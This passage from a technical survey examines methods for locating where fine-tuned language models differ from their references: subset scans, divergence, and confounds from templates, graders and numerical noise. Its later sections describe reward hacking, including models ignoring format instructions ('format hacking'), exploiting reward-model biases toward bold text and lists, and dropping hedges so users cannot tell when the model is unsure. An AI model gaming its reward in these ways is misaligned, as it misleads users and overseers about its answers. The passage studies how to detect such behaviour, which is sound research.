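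A test of whether the method finds known differences compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a person with a particular trait. It covered 36 traits, with four runs for each, and every trait was tested on prompts about the other 35. When instructed to answer as a Hindu, for example, the model answered a prompt about same-sex attraction by discussing the Vedas and dharma.

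On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups had a validated difference, and the share of groups with one was 98.8%. Another language model judged that the descriptions from 65% of the groups matched the injected trait, and every run produced at least one match. (Two of the researchers labelled 60 descriptions to check this judge. They agreed with each other on 77% and with the judge on 83% and 77%.)

This is close to perfect as a test of whether the models differ, but nearly useless for finding where they differ, because almost every group is marked. The marks are correct, since the instruction came with every prompt. But an evaluator who had tested only the prompts about music would have found a significant difference and might well have concluded that the model had changed its views on music.

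The researchers also used each group's description to tell the models apart on prompts from other groups. The average AUC was 0.94 on prompts from the same group and 0.88 on prompts from other groups. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, about 86% of the separation carried over to prompts on other subjects.

### Distillation, editing and unlearning

Pope and colleagues then compared three modified Llama models with their originals. The first was trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which is a broad change. They made the second by editing the weights directly to overwrite ten facts. Other researchers had fine-tuned the third to forget Harry Potter.

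The prompts came from Persona, TruthfulQA (817 questions about common misconceptions) and BOLD (23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish). The table gives averages over three runs. The AUCs cover only the validated descriptions.

| Change | Prompts | Groups with a validated difference | AUC within the group | AUC across other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Persona | 108 of 135 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
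| Distillation | BOLD | 25.3 of 50 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| Distillation | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 41 of 135 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| Knowledge editing | BOLD | 37.3 of 50 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| Knowledge editing | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 0 of 135 | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 10 of 50 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 0.67 of 15 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

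Unlearning produced the fewest findings even though it had the most sensitive test, with 400 ratings per description against 120 for distillation and 200 for knowledge editing. All its clear effects were on BOLD, where the unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. None of the descriptions mentions Harry Potter. An evaluator with only the Persona prompts would have found nothing, so a scan that finds no differences can mean that the prompts did not reveal the change.

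The researchers take the near-empty results for unlearning as evidence that the method doesn't produce false positives. This is reassuring, but the unlearned model does differ from the original, so these comparisons aren't true controls. A better control would compare two separate batches of responses from the same model, where the procedure should report one or more differences in at most 5% of runs.

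The map also depends on which model does the rating. When Gemini replaced Qwen as the rater, the average number of validated differences per prompt set after knowledge editing fell from 29.3 to 14. Of the descriptions in the top fifth by AUC under at least one rater, between 20% and 67% were in the top fifth under both, depending on the model and the prompts. A scan of divergence needs no rater, which is an advantage for locating a change, but the divergence alone doesn't describe what changed.

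The choice of measure matters at least as much. The Persona dataset scores a model by the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether it agrees with a statement. After distillation, this probability moved by only 0.04 for narcissism, yet the AUC for that category was 0.90, because the distilled model had started to analyse the statements step by step. Across categories, the change in the "yes" probability was almost uncorrelated with the AUC. A map of divergence at the first token of each answer could therefore look quite different from a map of divergence over whole responses.

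### One type of prompt against the rest

A test within a group of prompts checks whether the models differ on those prompts. To locate a change, we need to know whether they differ more on those prompts than on others.

The gap between the two AUCs gives a first indication of whether a difference is specific to one group. After knowledge editing, one group of BOLD prompts was mostly about actors. The original model described them as entertainers, while the edited model described them as political figures, often with ties to Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had inserted Tirana, the Albanian capital, as an answer. The description of this difference had an AUC of 0.877 within the group and 0.555 elsewhere, so the difference was mostly confined to that group. One description of the distilled model had an AUC of 0.919 in the group it came from and 0.952 elsewhere, so it wasn't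 specific to that group.

However, the gap concerns one description, and the models may differ elsewhere in other ways. They did so after knowledge editing, when about 37 of the 50 BOLD groups had a validated difference. Selection also widens the gap, because the method keeps only descriptions that scored well within their group, and some of them did so by chance. With 400 ratings, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.03. The gap for unlearning on BOLD is 0.037, so chance could account for much of it.

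With divergence, an evaluator can make the comparison directly. For each prompt, take the suspect model's average divergence from the reference per token, and subtract the average for harmless fine-tuned models on the same prompt. Call the result the excess. The contrast for group g is

$$\Delta_g=\text{mean excess in } g-\text{mean excess in all other groups.}$$

Suppose there are ten groups of 40 prompts. The mean excess is 0.03 nats in nine groups and 0.06 in the tenth, and the standard deviation across the prompts in a group is 0.06, so each group's mean has a standard error of 0.0095. If we test whether each group's excess is above zero, the nine ordinary groups are 3.2 standard errors above zero and the tenth is 6.3, so all ten pass a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005. If we test each group against the rest, the tenth is 0.03 higher with a standard error of 0.01, which gives a p-value of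 about 0.001. The other nine are all slightly below the rest, so only the tenth passes.

The excess can be defined as a difference or as a ratio. If harmless divergence is 0.02 on arithmetic and 0.06 on stories, and the suspect model doubles both, the difference is three times as large on stories but the ratio is the same. Kulldorff's score uses ratios, so it would not flag either group. Either definition is defensible, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results. Affected groups can also make each other harder to detect, because each one raises the average that the others are compared with. Comparing with the median group reduces this problem as long as fewer than half the groups are affected.

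### Searching combinations of attributes

Testing each group of prompts against the rest only works if someone has already defined suitable groups. Subset scanning searches for the group as well. The method has roots in disease surveillance, where *Fast Multidimensional Subset Scan for Outbreak Detection and Characterization* (Neill and Kumar, 2013) looks for both an outbreak and the characteristics of the people affected. For prompts, a region is a list of allowed values for each attribute, such as "legal or tax requests, in French, of any length", so no map is needed.

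There are many such regions. An attribute with k values has 2^k − 1 non-empty sets of allowed values, and *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023), which scans for unfair recommendations, counts the regions by multiplying these numbers across attributes. In *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets*, Mulang', Ogallo and colleagues (2021) searched the records of 337,078 patients with knee arthritis for a group with unusually many joint replacements. They used five attributes with 5, 2, 5, 2 and 9 values, which gives about 4.4 million regions. The highest-scoring region included patients aged 55 to 64 who lived in one of three parts of the United States and had one of several employment statuses.

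The closest match to comparing language models is the method in *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (McFowland, Somanchi and Neill, 2018), which searches a randomised experiment for the people whom the treatment affected most. In our case, the suspect model's responses would take the place of the treated people, and responses from harmless fine-tuned models would take the place of the untreated.

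The first step gives each of the suspect's responses a p-value by ranking its divergence against those of harmless responses to prompts with the same attributes. An outbreak scan similarly ranks the real map's highest score against those of the artificial maps. The attributes have to match because stories, for example, may diverge more than arithmetic under any fine-tuning.

If the suspect is no different from the harmless models, a share α of its p-values should be at or below any level α. The Berk–Jones score measures how far a region exceeds this expectation. If the region S has N p-values and N_α of them are at or below α, its score is

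$$F_{\alpha}(S)=N_\alpha\log\frac{N_\alpha/N}{\alpha}+(N-N_\alpha)\log\frac{1-N_\alpha/N}{1-\alpha}$$

when N_α/N is above α, and 0 otherwise. This is N times the KL divergence between the observed and expected shares of low p-values. (It is a different quantity from the divergence between the two models, which went into the p-values.)

The scan tries many levels of α and keeps the highest score, so it can find either a few extreme responses or many mildly unusual ones. If 10 of 40 p-values are at or below 0.05, where we expect two, the score is 9.0. If 35 of 40 are at or below 0.5, where we expect 20, the score is 12.7, although perhaps none of those responses is remarkable alone.

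### Why the search is fast

The scan can find the best set of values for one attribute without trying every set. Neill (2012) proved in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* that many common scores, including Kulldorff's, have the linear-time subset scanning property. With such a score, we can sort the values by priority, which for the Berk–Jones score is their share of low p-values, and the best set is always the top *k* values for some *k*.

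This is because a set that skips a higher-priority value but includes a lower-priority one can't be the only best set. Either adding the skipped value or dropping the included one gives a score at least as high.

For example, suppose there are 20 responses for each of four tasks, so one p-value per task should be at or below 0.05. Legal requests have eight, tax requests six, coding two and stories one. The scan needs to score four sets instead of 15:

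| Tasks in the region | Low p-values | Responses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 8 | 20 | 11.1 |
| Legal, tax | 14 | 40 | 17.4 |
| Legal, tax, coding | 16 | 60 | 15.4 |
| All four | 17 | 80 | 12.8 |

With several attributes, the scan finds the best set of values for one attribute while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next, and continues until the score stops rising. For the knee patients, one pass through the attributes requires scoring 23 sets at each α. The search can get stuck at a region that can't be improved by changing only one attribute, so the scan repeats the search from many random starting points. In simulations by McFowland and colleagues, each search needed no more than about five rounds on average.

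The best region can still leave out weaker effects. If the tax requests had three low p-values instead of six, adding them to the legal requests would lower the score from 11.1 to 10.9, even though only one low p-value would be expected by chance. McFowland and colleagues prove that the scan finds exactly the right region if the effect is similar in all the affected combinations of attributes and clearly stronger there than in the others. Fine-tuning often won't affect all those combinations similarly. So a scan that reports only legal requests doesn't show that tax requests are unaffected.

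Regions defined by lists of values also have a fixed shape. If a model changed on legal requests in French and tax requests in Spanish, the smallest region that contains both also includes legal requests in Spanish and tax requests in French. A search over arbitrary sets of combinations would avoid this, but it can much more easily collect combinations that stand out only by chance. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (a 2022 paper) points out that such a search can return disconnected pieces of a network. Disconnected results aren't an error for prompts with no spatial or network structure, but they are harder to describe.

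### The best score when nothing differs

McFowland and colleagues calculate how high the best score rises by chance. It approaches about 0.2 times the number of combinations of attributes when the treatment has no effect, each combination has many responses, and the search can choose any set of combinations. The knee data have 900 possible combinations, so a score of about 180 would be unremarkable for that kind of search. A search limited to lists of values can't score higher than the unrestricted search and will usually score less, but nobody can judge its best score without a comparison.

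The recommended test is a permutation test, and its conclusion depends on what is shuffled. Shuffling responses between the suspect and the harmless models tests whether the suspect differs from them anywhere. A uniform change would give a significant result, as an injected persona did in almost every group.

To test for a local change, the evaluator can rank each prompt's excess among all the suspect's prompts, then shuffle the excesses among the prompts while leaving the attributes in place. A uniform change doesn't affect these ranks, so a significant region has more excess than the rest. The test thus searches for a type of prompt and compares it with the rest at the same time. It assumes that the excess varies about equally within every combination of attributes. Dividing each excess by its typical spread in harmless models would help satisfy this assumption.

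### Scans inside neural networks

Researchers have used subset scans on machine-learning models for a decade. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) searches for groups of people for whom a classifier's predicted probabilities are wrong, and compares the best score with scores from simulated data in which the predictions are right. This is the nearest precedent for scanning types of prompt, because its regions are combinations of attributes and it looks for errors in a model's output.

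Most later work scans activations, the numbers that a network computes internally, so a region is a set of inputs together with a set of the network's units. *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (Cintas, Das and colleagues, 2022) scanned the output of small image generators for images that people had labelled as creative. The scan distinguished batches in which 10% of the images were creative from ordinary batches, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97 on three datasets. Scanning one image at a time gave only 0.53 to 0.63, so pooling images helped, as pooling neighbouring districts does.

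*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* measures how accurately such a scan picks out individual texts. The test sets contained 800 statements about cities, 10% of them false, and the scan's reference set contained only true statements. At one layer of OPT-6.7B, 45% of the statements the scan flagged were false, and it found 60% of the false ones. For a classifier trained on labelled false statements about other topics, these figures were 33% and 74%. On BERT, an older and smaller model, about 10% of the statements the scan flagged were false, no better than picking at random. The scan used the Higher Criticism score, which divides the surplus of low p-values by its standard deviation and tends to favour small regions.

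*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) applied a scan to statements that express 14 political, ethical and personality traits. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the ethical views shared 17.6% of the activations, while between 2.1% and 5.5% were unique to each political view. The scan locates traits within one model rather than prompts on which two models differ, but the same p-values and search would work with divergence in place of activations.

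### Testing the group on new prompts

A scan's p-value accounts for the search, but its estimate of the change in the region it selects is still too high on average. If 50 groups have the same true excess and the evaluator measures each with the same standard error, the highest measurement will be about 2.2 standard errors above the true value on average. Measuring the selected region again on new prompts gives an estimate without this bias.

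They also protect against searches that the permutation test doesn't account for. If an evaluator clusters prompts by their embeddings alone, the borders don't depend on the divergence unless the evaluator tries, say, 15, 50 and 200 clusters and keeps the most striking map. Groups built from the models' differences, as in *BehaviorBox*, always depend on those differences.

The remedy is to keep the region's definition fixed, collect new prompts inside and outside it, and test for a difference between the two sets. For clusters, this means assigning each new prompt to the nearest existing centre instead of clustering again. McFowland and colleagues likewise present their scan's findings as hypotheses for further testing. Their scan of a Tennessee school experiment suggested that a teacher's aide in a regular-size class had helped one group of pupils, although researchers generally considered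 the aides ineffective.

New responses to the old prompts can show that the models differ on those prompts, but not that they differ on other prompts of the same type. Pope and colleagues therefore kept all the responses to a prompt on the same side of their split. Otherwise, the descriptions could have passed the test because the test responses were near-copies of the ones they came from.

Many responses to one prompt also carry less information than the same number of responses to separate prompts. Suppose an evaluator samples 40 responses to each of ten prompts, and the divergences of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average divergence is then 1 + 39 × 0.3, or 12.7, times what it would be with one response to each of 400 separate prompts, so the 400 responses carry only as much information as about 31 independent ones. Sampling more responses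 to the same ten prompts could never raise that number above about 33.

The 15 groups in TruthfulQA contain only about 54 questions each, and Pope and colleagues used 200 ratings per description for knowledge editing, so several ratings share a question. The Mann–Whitney test treats these ratings as independent, which may make some of the p-values somewhat too low. Both models answered the same questions, which probably reduces the error. An evaluator can avoid the problem by first averaging the responses to each prompt, and by keeping each prompt's responses together in any shuffle.

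## How can template effects and measurement errors be told from a real change?

A difference found in one group of prompts can reappear on new prompts of the same kind even if fine-tuning did not change the model more there than elsewhere. The template, the grader and the software that computes the probabilities all affect the measurements, usually in the same way for new prompts as for old ones. Collecting more data then only makes the false finding more statistically significant. To expose it, an evaluator has to vary all three.

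### How a template creates an apparent change

Suppose the policy is a chat model and the reference is the base model it came from. The policy was trained on text in which a special token opens the user's turn, but the reference may never have been trained on that token. If both models are given the chat template, the reference may predict badly only because the text is unlike its training data. If each model is given its own template, the text before each position differs between them, so the divergence reflects differences between the templates as well as between the models.

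The prompt template can have a very large effect on a model's score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with a Qwen template that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, and 0.0% with DeepSeek's R1 template, which describes a conversation with an assistant that reasons between tags. An evaluator who used only the R1 template would wrongly attribute all of a fine-tuned model's mathematical ability to the fine-tuning.

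### Crossing models with templates

In a crossed design, both models answer the same prompts under every template. Suppose an evaluator runs 400 prompts under two templates, one plain and one that tells the model to be brief, and records how often each model answers without showing any working.

| | Plain template | Brief template | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
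| Policy | 15% | 65% | 50 points |
| Difference | 5 points | 35 points | 30 points |

The policy skips its working in 65% of responses under the brief template, 55 points more than the reference does under the plain one. The brief template adds 20 points for the reference, and switching from the reference to the policy adds 5 under the plain template. If these two effects added up, the policy would skip its working in 35% of responses under the brief template. The other 30 points are the interaction between the template and the model.

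Only the interaction between model and template shows that fine-tuning changed the behaviour more under one template than the other. With only a template effect, both models would react to the brief template in the same way, and with only a model effect, fine-tuning would have changed the behaviour equally under both templates.

The standard error of this interaction is about 4 points if the responses are independent, so chance is not a plausible explanation. When all four cells are equally noisy, an interaction has twice the standard error of the model effect averaged over both templates, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many prompts. The interaction also depends on the scale, as excess divergence does. If the brief template raised the policy's rate from 15% to 45%, there would be an interaction of 10 points in differences but none in ratios, because the template triples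 the reference's rate too.

Divergence doesn't fit into the four cells, because each value already compares two models. Higher divergence under one template suggests an interaction, but it doesn't show which model the template affects. To find out, the evaluator can place the same response after each template and measure how much each model's predictions change between the two. If the reference's predictions change a lot and the policy's hardly change, the template is probably just unusual input for the reference.

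### When the interaction comes from the reference

Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, under each of the three templates. With a suitable set of training questions, all the copies ended up at about 40%.

| Template | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 7.9% | about 40% | about 32 points |
| Qwen | 24.2% | about 40% | about 16 points |
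| None | 33.1% | about 40% | about 7 points |

The gain under the R1 template is more than four times the gain without a template, but only because the base model started much lower with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template destroys an ability that training then rebuilds. They trained a separate copy of the model for each template, so these results don't show how one trained policy would score under all three.

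*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that templates also significantly change the measured scores of the base model Qwen2.5-32B. *Sparse but Critical* used that model as its reference, so the share of changed positions it found might also depend on the template. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that several widely cited gains from reinforcement learning shrank substantially or disappeared once the prompts, generation budgets and dataset versions matched.

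Harmless fine-tuning can produce an interaction too. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that fine-tuning by imitation tends to make a model less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. A policy that handles every template well will differ most from its reference under the templates that the reference handles badly. Developers also create interactions deliberately. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trains models on 13 templates, each with its own rule for rewarding the layout of the response, so the policy should learn a different layout for some of them. The evaluator should therefore measure the same interaction in harmless fine-tuned models and check whether it is larger in the suspect model.

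### Correct answers in the wrong notation

A change in answer format can look like a complete loss of ability. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and conversation. Prompts from GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, required the final answer after four hash signs, while those from the harder Hendrycks-MATH required it in a box. Three of the resulting models, each trained with a different reward model, used the box for both.

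| Source of the reward | GSM8K | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.99 | 19.80 |
| SkyLlama | 0.00 | 35.80 |
| SkyQwen | 0.00 | 67.00 |
| SeedX | 0.00 | 72.60 |
| Hand-written rules | 95.30 | 53.80 |

The zeros can't measure arithmetic ability, since a policy that solves 72.6% of the harder problems can surely solve some of the easier ones. The score of 31.99 before training may be too low for the same reason. If so, part of the rise to 95.30 under the hand-written rules also comes from notation.

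There was still a real change, however, because the three policies ignored an explicit instruction. Their reward models evidently didn't penalise them for it, which is why Feng and colleagues call the behaviour "format hacking". A scan that flagged the GSM8K prompts would correctly locate this change, but an evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the model had lost the ability to add. To measure arithmetic separately from instruction following, the evaluator could pair every problem with each of the two notation instructions and accept either notation when grading.

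Regrading the same responses is an easy first check for measurement error. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave five models multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and graded only the first character of each response. The models averaged 79.6% over four prompts. Under a fifth prompt, which asked for reasoning first, they averaged 14.2%, and all five did worse than guessing. The grader marked many responses wrong because they began with a word such as "Let" or "First". Searching the same responses for phrases like "Final answer" raised the average to 75.5%. Having each model add a single letter after its reasoning instead gave an average of 80.8%. Almost all of the 65-point drop therefore came from the grader.

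Some responses contain no answer in the required place, so an evaluator should report how often this happens alongside accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained models to reason in Greek, and one fine-tuned model left out the required answer line in 70% of its responses on the Greek test. Further training on the format reduced this to 26%.

A change in answer format rarely explains all of a gain in accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), accuracy during training closely followed the number of boxed answers, so learning the format explained much of the gain. But on some benchmarks accuracy kept rising after the share of boxed answers was high, which suggests reasoning improved as well.

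### Rewording the prompt

Even with a fixed template, rewording a prompt without changing the task can alter the results. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared ten models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on four versions of each prompt, which differed in phrasing, order, framing and the use of worked examples. On SST-2, a test of whether a film review is positive or negative, the gap between the best and worst versions was 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B, 50 points for Mistral-7B and 91.6 points for DeepSeek-R1-7B. DeepSeek-R1-7B usually reasons before it answers, so the grader may again explain part of its gap. Larger models were not reliably more stable.

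*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier evidence, including a test of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrases changed the models' ranking. The ranking changed because wording affects models differently, so a comparison of two models under one wording may not hold under another.

Testing each task with several wordings gives a more realistic standard error because it includes the variation between wordings. Suppose the policy's score minus the reference's is 2, 9, −1, 6 and 4 points under five wordings. The average difference is 4 points with a standard error of 1.7, so the p-value is about 0.08. An evaluator who used only the second wording, with many prompts, would have reported a highly significant difference of 9 points.

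### Comparing the reference with itself

The most direct check on the measurements is to compare the reference with itself. The weights are the same on both sides, so any cluster the scan finds is false. If the data are sampled responses, the evaluator can compare two batches drawn with different random seeds. If the data are probabilities, the evaluator can run the reference on the same text in different software or on different hardware.

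Identical weights give different probabilities because computers round. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gets 1.00, because rounding removes each small number. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.01. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces disagreements between programs to the order of such sums, the low-level routines that compute them, the precision of the numbers, and the points at which the program rounds them.

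These small errors can have large effects on test scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Pape and colleagues that ran one model in five inference engines, the programs that generate a model's responses. Accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points, partly because of default settings that users could have corrected. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the type and number of processors and how many requests they handled at once. Across 12 set-ups, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9 points, or about three of the 30 problems. The standard deviation was almost zero with 32-bit numbers instead of BF16, a common 16-bit format. Scores also depend on the random seed, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that they remained volatile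 even after averaging over five seeds.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a rounding error grows when a model always chooses the most probable token. It compares responses from the same models run in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Between 49% and 100% of responses differed, depending on the model and task. In one test, 59 of 100 responses differed, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point examined. A single different token then changes the text that follows. For one model, 19% of GSM8K answers switched between right and wrong. Code was less affected: the same model's programs passed or failed the same tests in 97.6% of cases, although only 26.2% of its responses were identical.

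If an evaluator generates a response from each model and compares the texts, everything after the first different token would count as a difference. Having both models score the same text avoids this, because a rounding error at one position then doesn't change the words that follow.

### How numerical noise produces false clusters

The probabilities still contain numerical noise, and it isn't spread evenly. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran identical weights in a training program and an inference engine. They measured the difference in log odds, the log of a token's probability divided by one minus that probability. The typical size of this difference hardly depended on how confident the model was, but its effect on the probability did. With only two candidate tokens, a shift of 0.5 in log odds turns a probability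 of 50% into 62%, a JS divergence of about 0.008, but it turns 99% into 99.4%, a divergence of about 0.0002. Numerical noise is therefore highest where the model is undecided, which is also where *Sparse but Critical* found some of the changes after reinforcement learning.

The type of model matters even more. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, called experts, and a rounding error can change which experts it uses. In the model Yu and colleagues tested, the two programs used different experts in 3.7 of 24 layers on average. About 9.9% of the log probabilities compared differed between the programs by more than 0.5, against 0.003% in a "dense" model, which uses the whole network for every token.

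For example, suppose an evaluator runs the reference and the harmless models in BF16 but has the suspect only in FP8, a compressed 8-bit format. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured about 0.02 nats of numerical error per token for an FP8 engine. That is more than five times the average divergence in the earlier example, where one position in a 100-token response changed sharply. Suppose also that the error is 0.015 nats in nine groups of prompts and 0.045 in a tenth group, stories, where more positions have several plausible next tokens. If each group's mean has a standard error of 0.005, stories differ from the rest by almost six standard errors, although the suspect's original weights may be no different from a harmless model's. Testing new stories would seem to confirm the finding, because the same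 numerical error would recur.

The evaluator can separate the two sources by running the reference in both programs. For any token y,

$$\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\prime}(y)=\big[\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]+\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\prime}(y)\big]$$

where π and π_ref run in the same program and π′_ref is the reference in the other one. The first bracket reflects the change in the weights and the second only the change of program. Li and colleagues use a split of this kind during training. Running everything in one program at the same precision makes the second bracket zero, apart from small effects such as the number of requests processed together.

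Measurement noise affects some scans more than others. Counting only positions with a JS divergence above 0.1 removes most of the noise in a dense model, because a position split evenly between two tokens needs a shift of about 2.2 in log odds to reach that level. The largest change in any log probability that Yu and colleagues found was 1.0 in their dense model, compared with 10.5 in their mixture-of-experts model. A test that ranks exact divergences does not filter out small noise values. If harmless models leave confident positions below 0.0001, a noise value of 0.0002 ranks above all of them and gets the lowest possible p-value.

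The evaluator can also scan the divergence between pairs of runs of the reference and use the highest score from each pair to set a threshold, much as epidemiologists set thresholds from days without outbreaks. These runs take far less compute than harmless models because they need no training. Numerical noise may not always be recognizable from the flagged text, because it can look like a formatting artifact. In a test of Qwen3-8B, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a position where the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program, with the same weights, gave a higher probability to a colon and a blank line.

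### Differences between training runs

A threshold set from the reference model's own runs allows for measurement error but not for the ordinary effects of fine-tuning, so nearly every fine-tuned model would exceed it. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in research on whether language models all give the same answers. An earlier study had compared the similarity of responses to one prompt with that of responses to unrelated prompts, which was close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded the earlier study's threshold for convergence. Some of the original effect survived this stricter comparison, but much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt.

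For fine-tuning, the stricter comparison is between separate training runs. Li and colleagues train the same model several times with the same settings, use the average KL divergence between the resulting models as a noise floor, and express other differences as multiples of it. On one small model, training with responses from an FP8 engine and no correction led to a final difference of 12.7 times the floor, and a suitable correction reduced this to 0.8 times.

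A few training runs may not be enough to confirm a small effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* repeated one training run with three seeds and estimated from the spread that confirming a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 seeds per condition, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. By contrast, the model reasoned in Greek in every case under all three seeds. Because noise can differ this much between quantities, an evaluator needs to estimate it separately for each one.

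Numerical noise during training can also produce a real change. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports two training runs of a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, one with an ordinary inference engine and one with an engine that exactly matched the training program. The validation reward on AIME 2024 peaked at about 0.29 and then fell to 0.07 with the ordinary engine, but reached 0.53 with the matching engine. A scan that found a difference between the two resulting models would be correct, and running both in the same software would not remove the difference, because it is in their weights.

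## Does the location of a difference reveal reward exploitation?

Suppose a cluster survives every check on the template, the grader and the software, so fine-tuning really did change the model more there than elsewhere. The evaluator still doesn't know whether the policy is exploiting its reward or has only changed its formatting. There is a plausible argument that the location can settle this:

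1. Formatting changes gather at the openings and endings of responses and at layout tokens such as bullets, and they recur whatever the topic.
2. Exploitation gathers where the reward is easiest to fool, for instance on questions that the judge grades badly.
3. These are different places, so the location of a cluster shows which kind of change it is.

The argument also assumes that exploitation makes the policy differ from the reference, since otherwise there is no cluster to locate. These assumptions sometimes hold, but a location's value as evidence of exploitation depends on how much more common it is among exploits than among formatting artifacts.

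### How far a location can shift the odds

In a hypothetical set of 100 clusters from past audits, 20 were exploitation and 80 were formatting artifacts. Before looking at its location, an evaluator would give a new cluster a 20% chance of being exploitation. If 30% of the exploits and 10% of the artifacts were in the middle of coding responses, that location would contain six exploits and eight artifacts. A new cluster there would then have a 6/14, or 43%, chance of being exploitation.

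The same calculation in odds is

$$\frac{P(E\mid L)}{P(F\mid L)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(L\mid E)}{P(L\mid F)}=\frac{1}{4}\times 3=\frac{3}{4}$$

where E is exploitation, F is a formatting artifact and L is the location. A location that is three times as common under exploitation more than doubles the probability, but an artifact is still the better bet. To reach 90%, the location would have to be 36 times as common under exploitation. A second cluster in an equally telling place would raise 43% to 69%, but only if the clusters were independent evidence, and two clusters in one model may well have the same cause.

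This calculation doesn't use the scan's p-value, so more data can make it nearly certain that the cluster exists without changing the ratio of 3.

Nobody appears to have measured this ratio for divergence between language models. Doing so would require divergence maps for many fine-tuned models with known exploits or artifacts. The available evidence addresses the premises separately, and much of it suggests that the ratio is often close to 1.

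### When the format is the exploit

A policy can exploit its reward through formatting, so the argument should not treat formatting and exploitation as alternatives. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues group formatting exploits with verbosity and excessive politeness, and call this group the most common form of reward hacking.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how much judges and reward models favour particular formats. They took responses with a feature such as bold text, removed only that feature, and checked which version each model preferred. An unbiased model would choose each version about half the time. Over 200 pairs per feature, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. Of the six other models, four preferred bold text more than 95% of the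 time, but preferences for emojis ranged from 15% to 97%. So extra emojis could be an exploit under one reward model and lower the policy's reward under another, although the divergence map would look the same.

A small amount of data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues added pairs that favoured lists to a reward model's training data. The added pairs equalled only 0.7% of the original data, but they raised the model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

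Those models are from 2024, but newer reward models have biases too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, most of them among the strongest available, and found biases related to length, hedging, answer order and the style of particular language models. Several of the newer ones had overcorrected for length and penalised long answers, even correct ones. When the correct answer began with the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

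A policy trained with one of these reward models could exploit the reward by dropping such phrases, and users could then no longer tell when the policy was unsure. The divergence would be concentrated at the openings of responses, on every topic, and would look like a harmless change of tone.

Other exploits change punctuation or length. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) lists several that appeared during training with a small judge, including overlong replies, repetition of recent turns, and parentheses that offered several alternative replies at once. A longer reply moves the end token, where many formatting changes also show up. Exploits also appear in the middle of text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that some models trained to write stories inserted stray non-English tokens into their sentences, and attributes this to reward hacking. An evaluator judging by location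 and appearance would probably take those tokens for a software fault.

### Where a reward is easiest to fool

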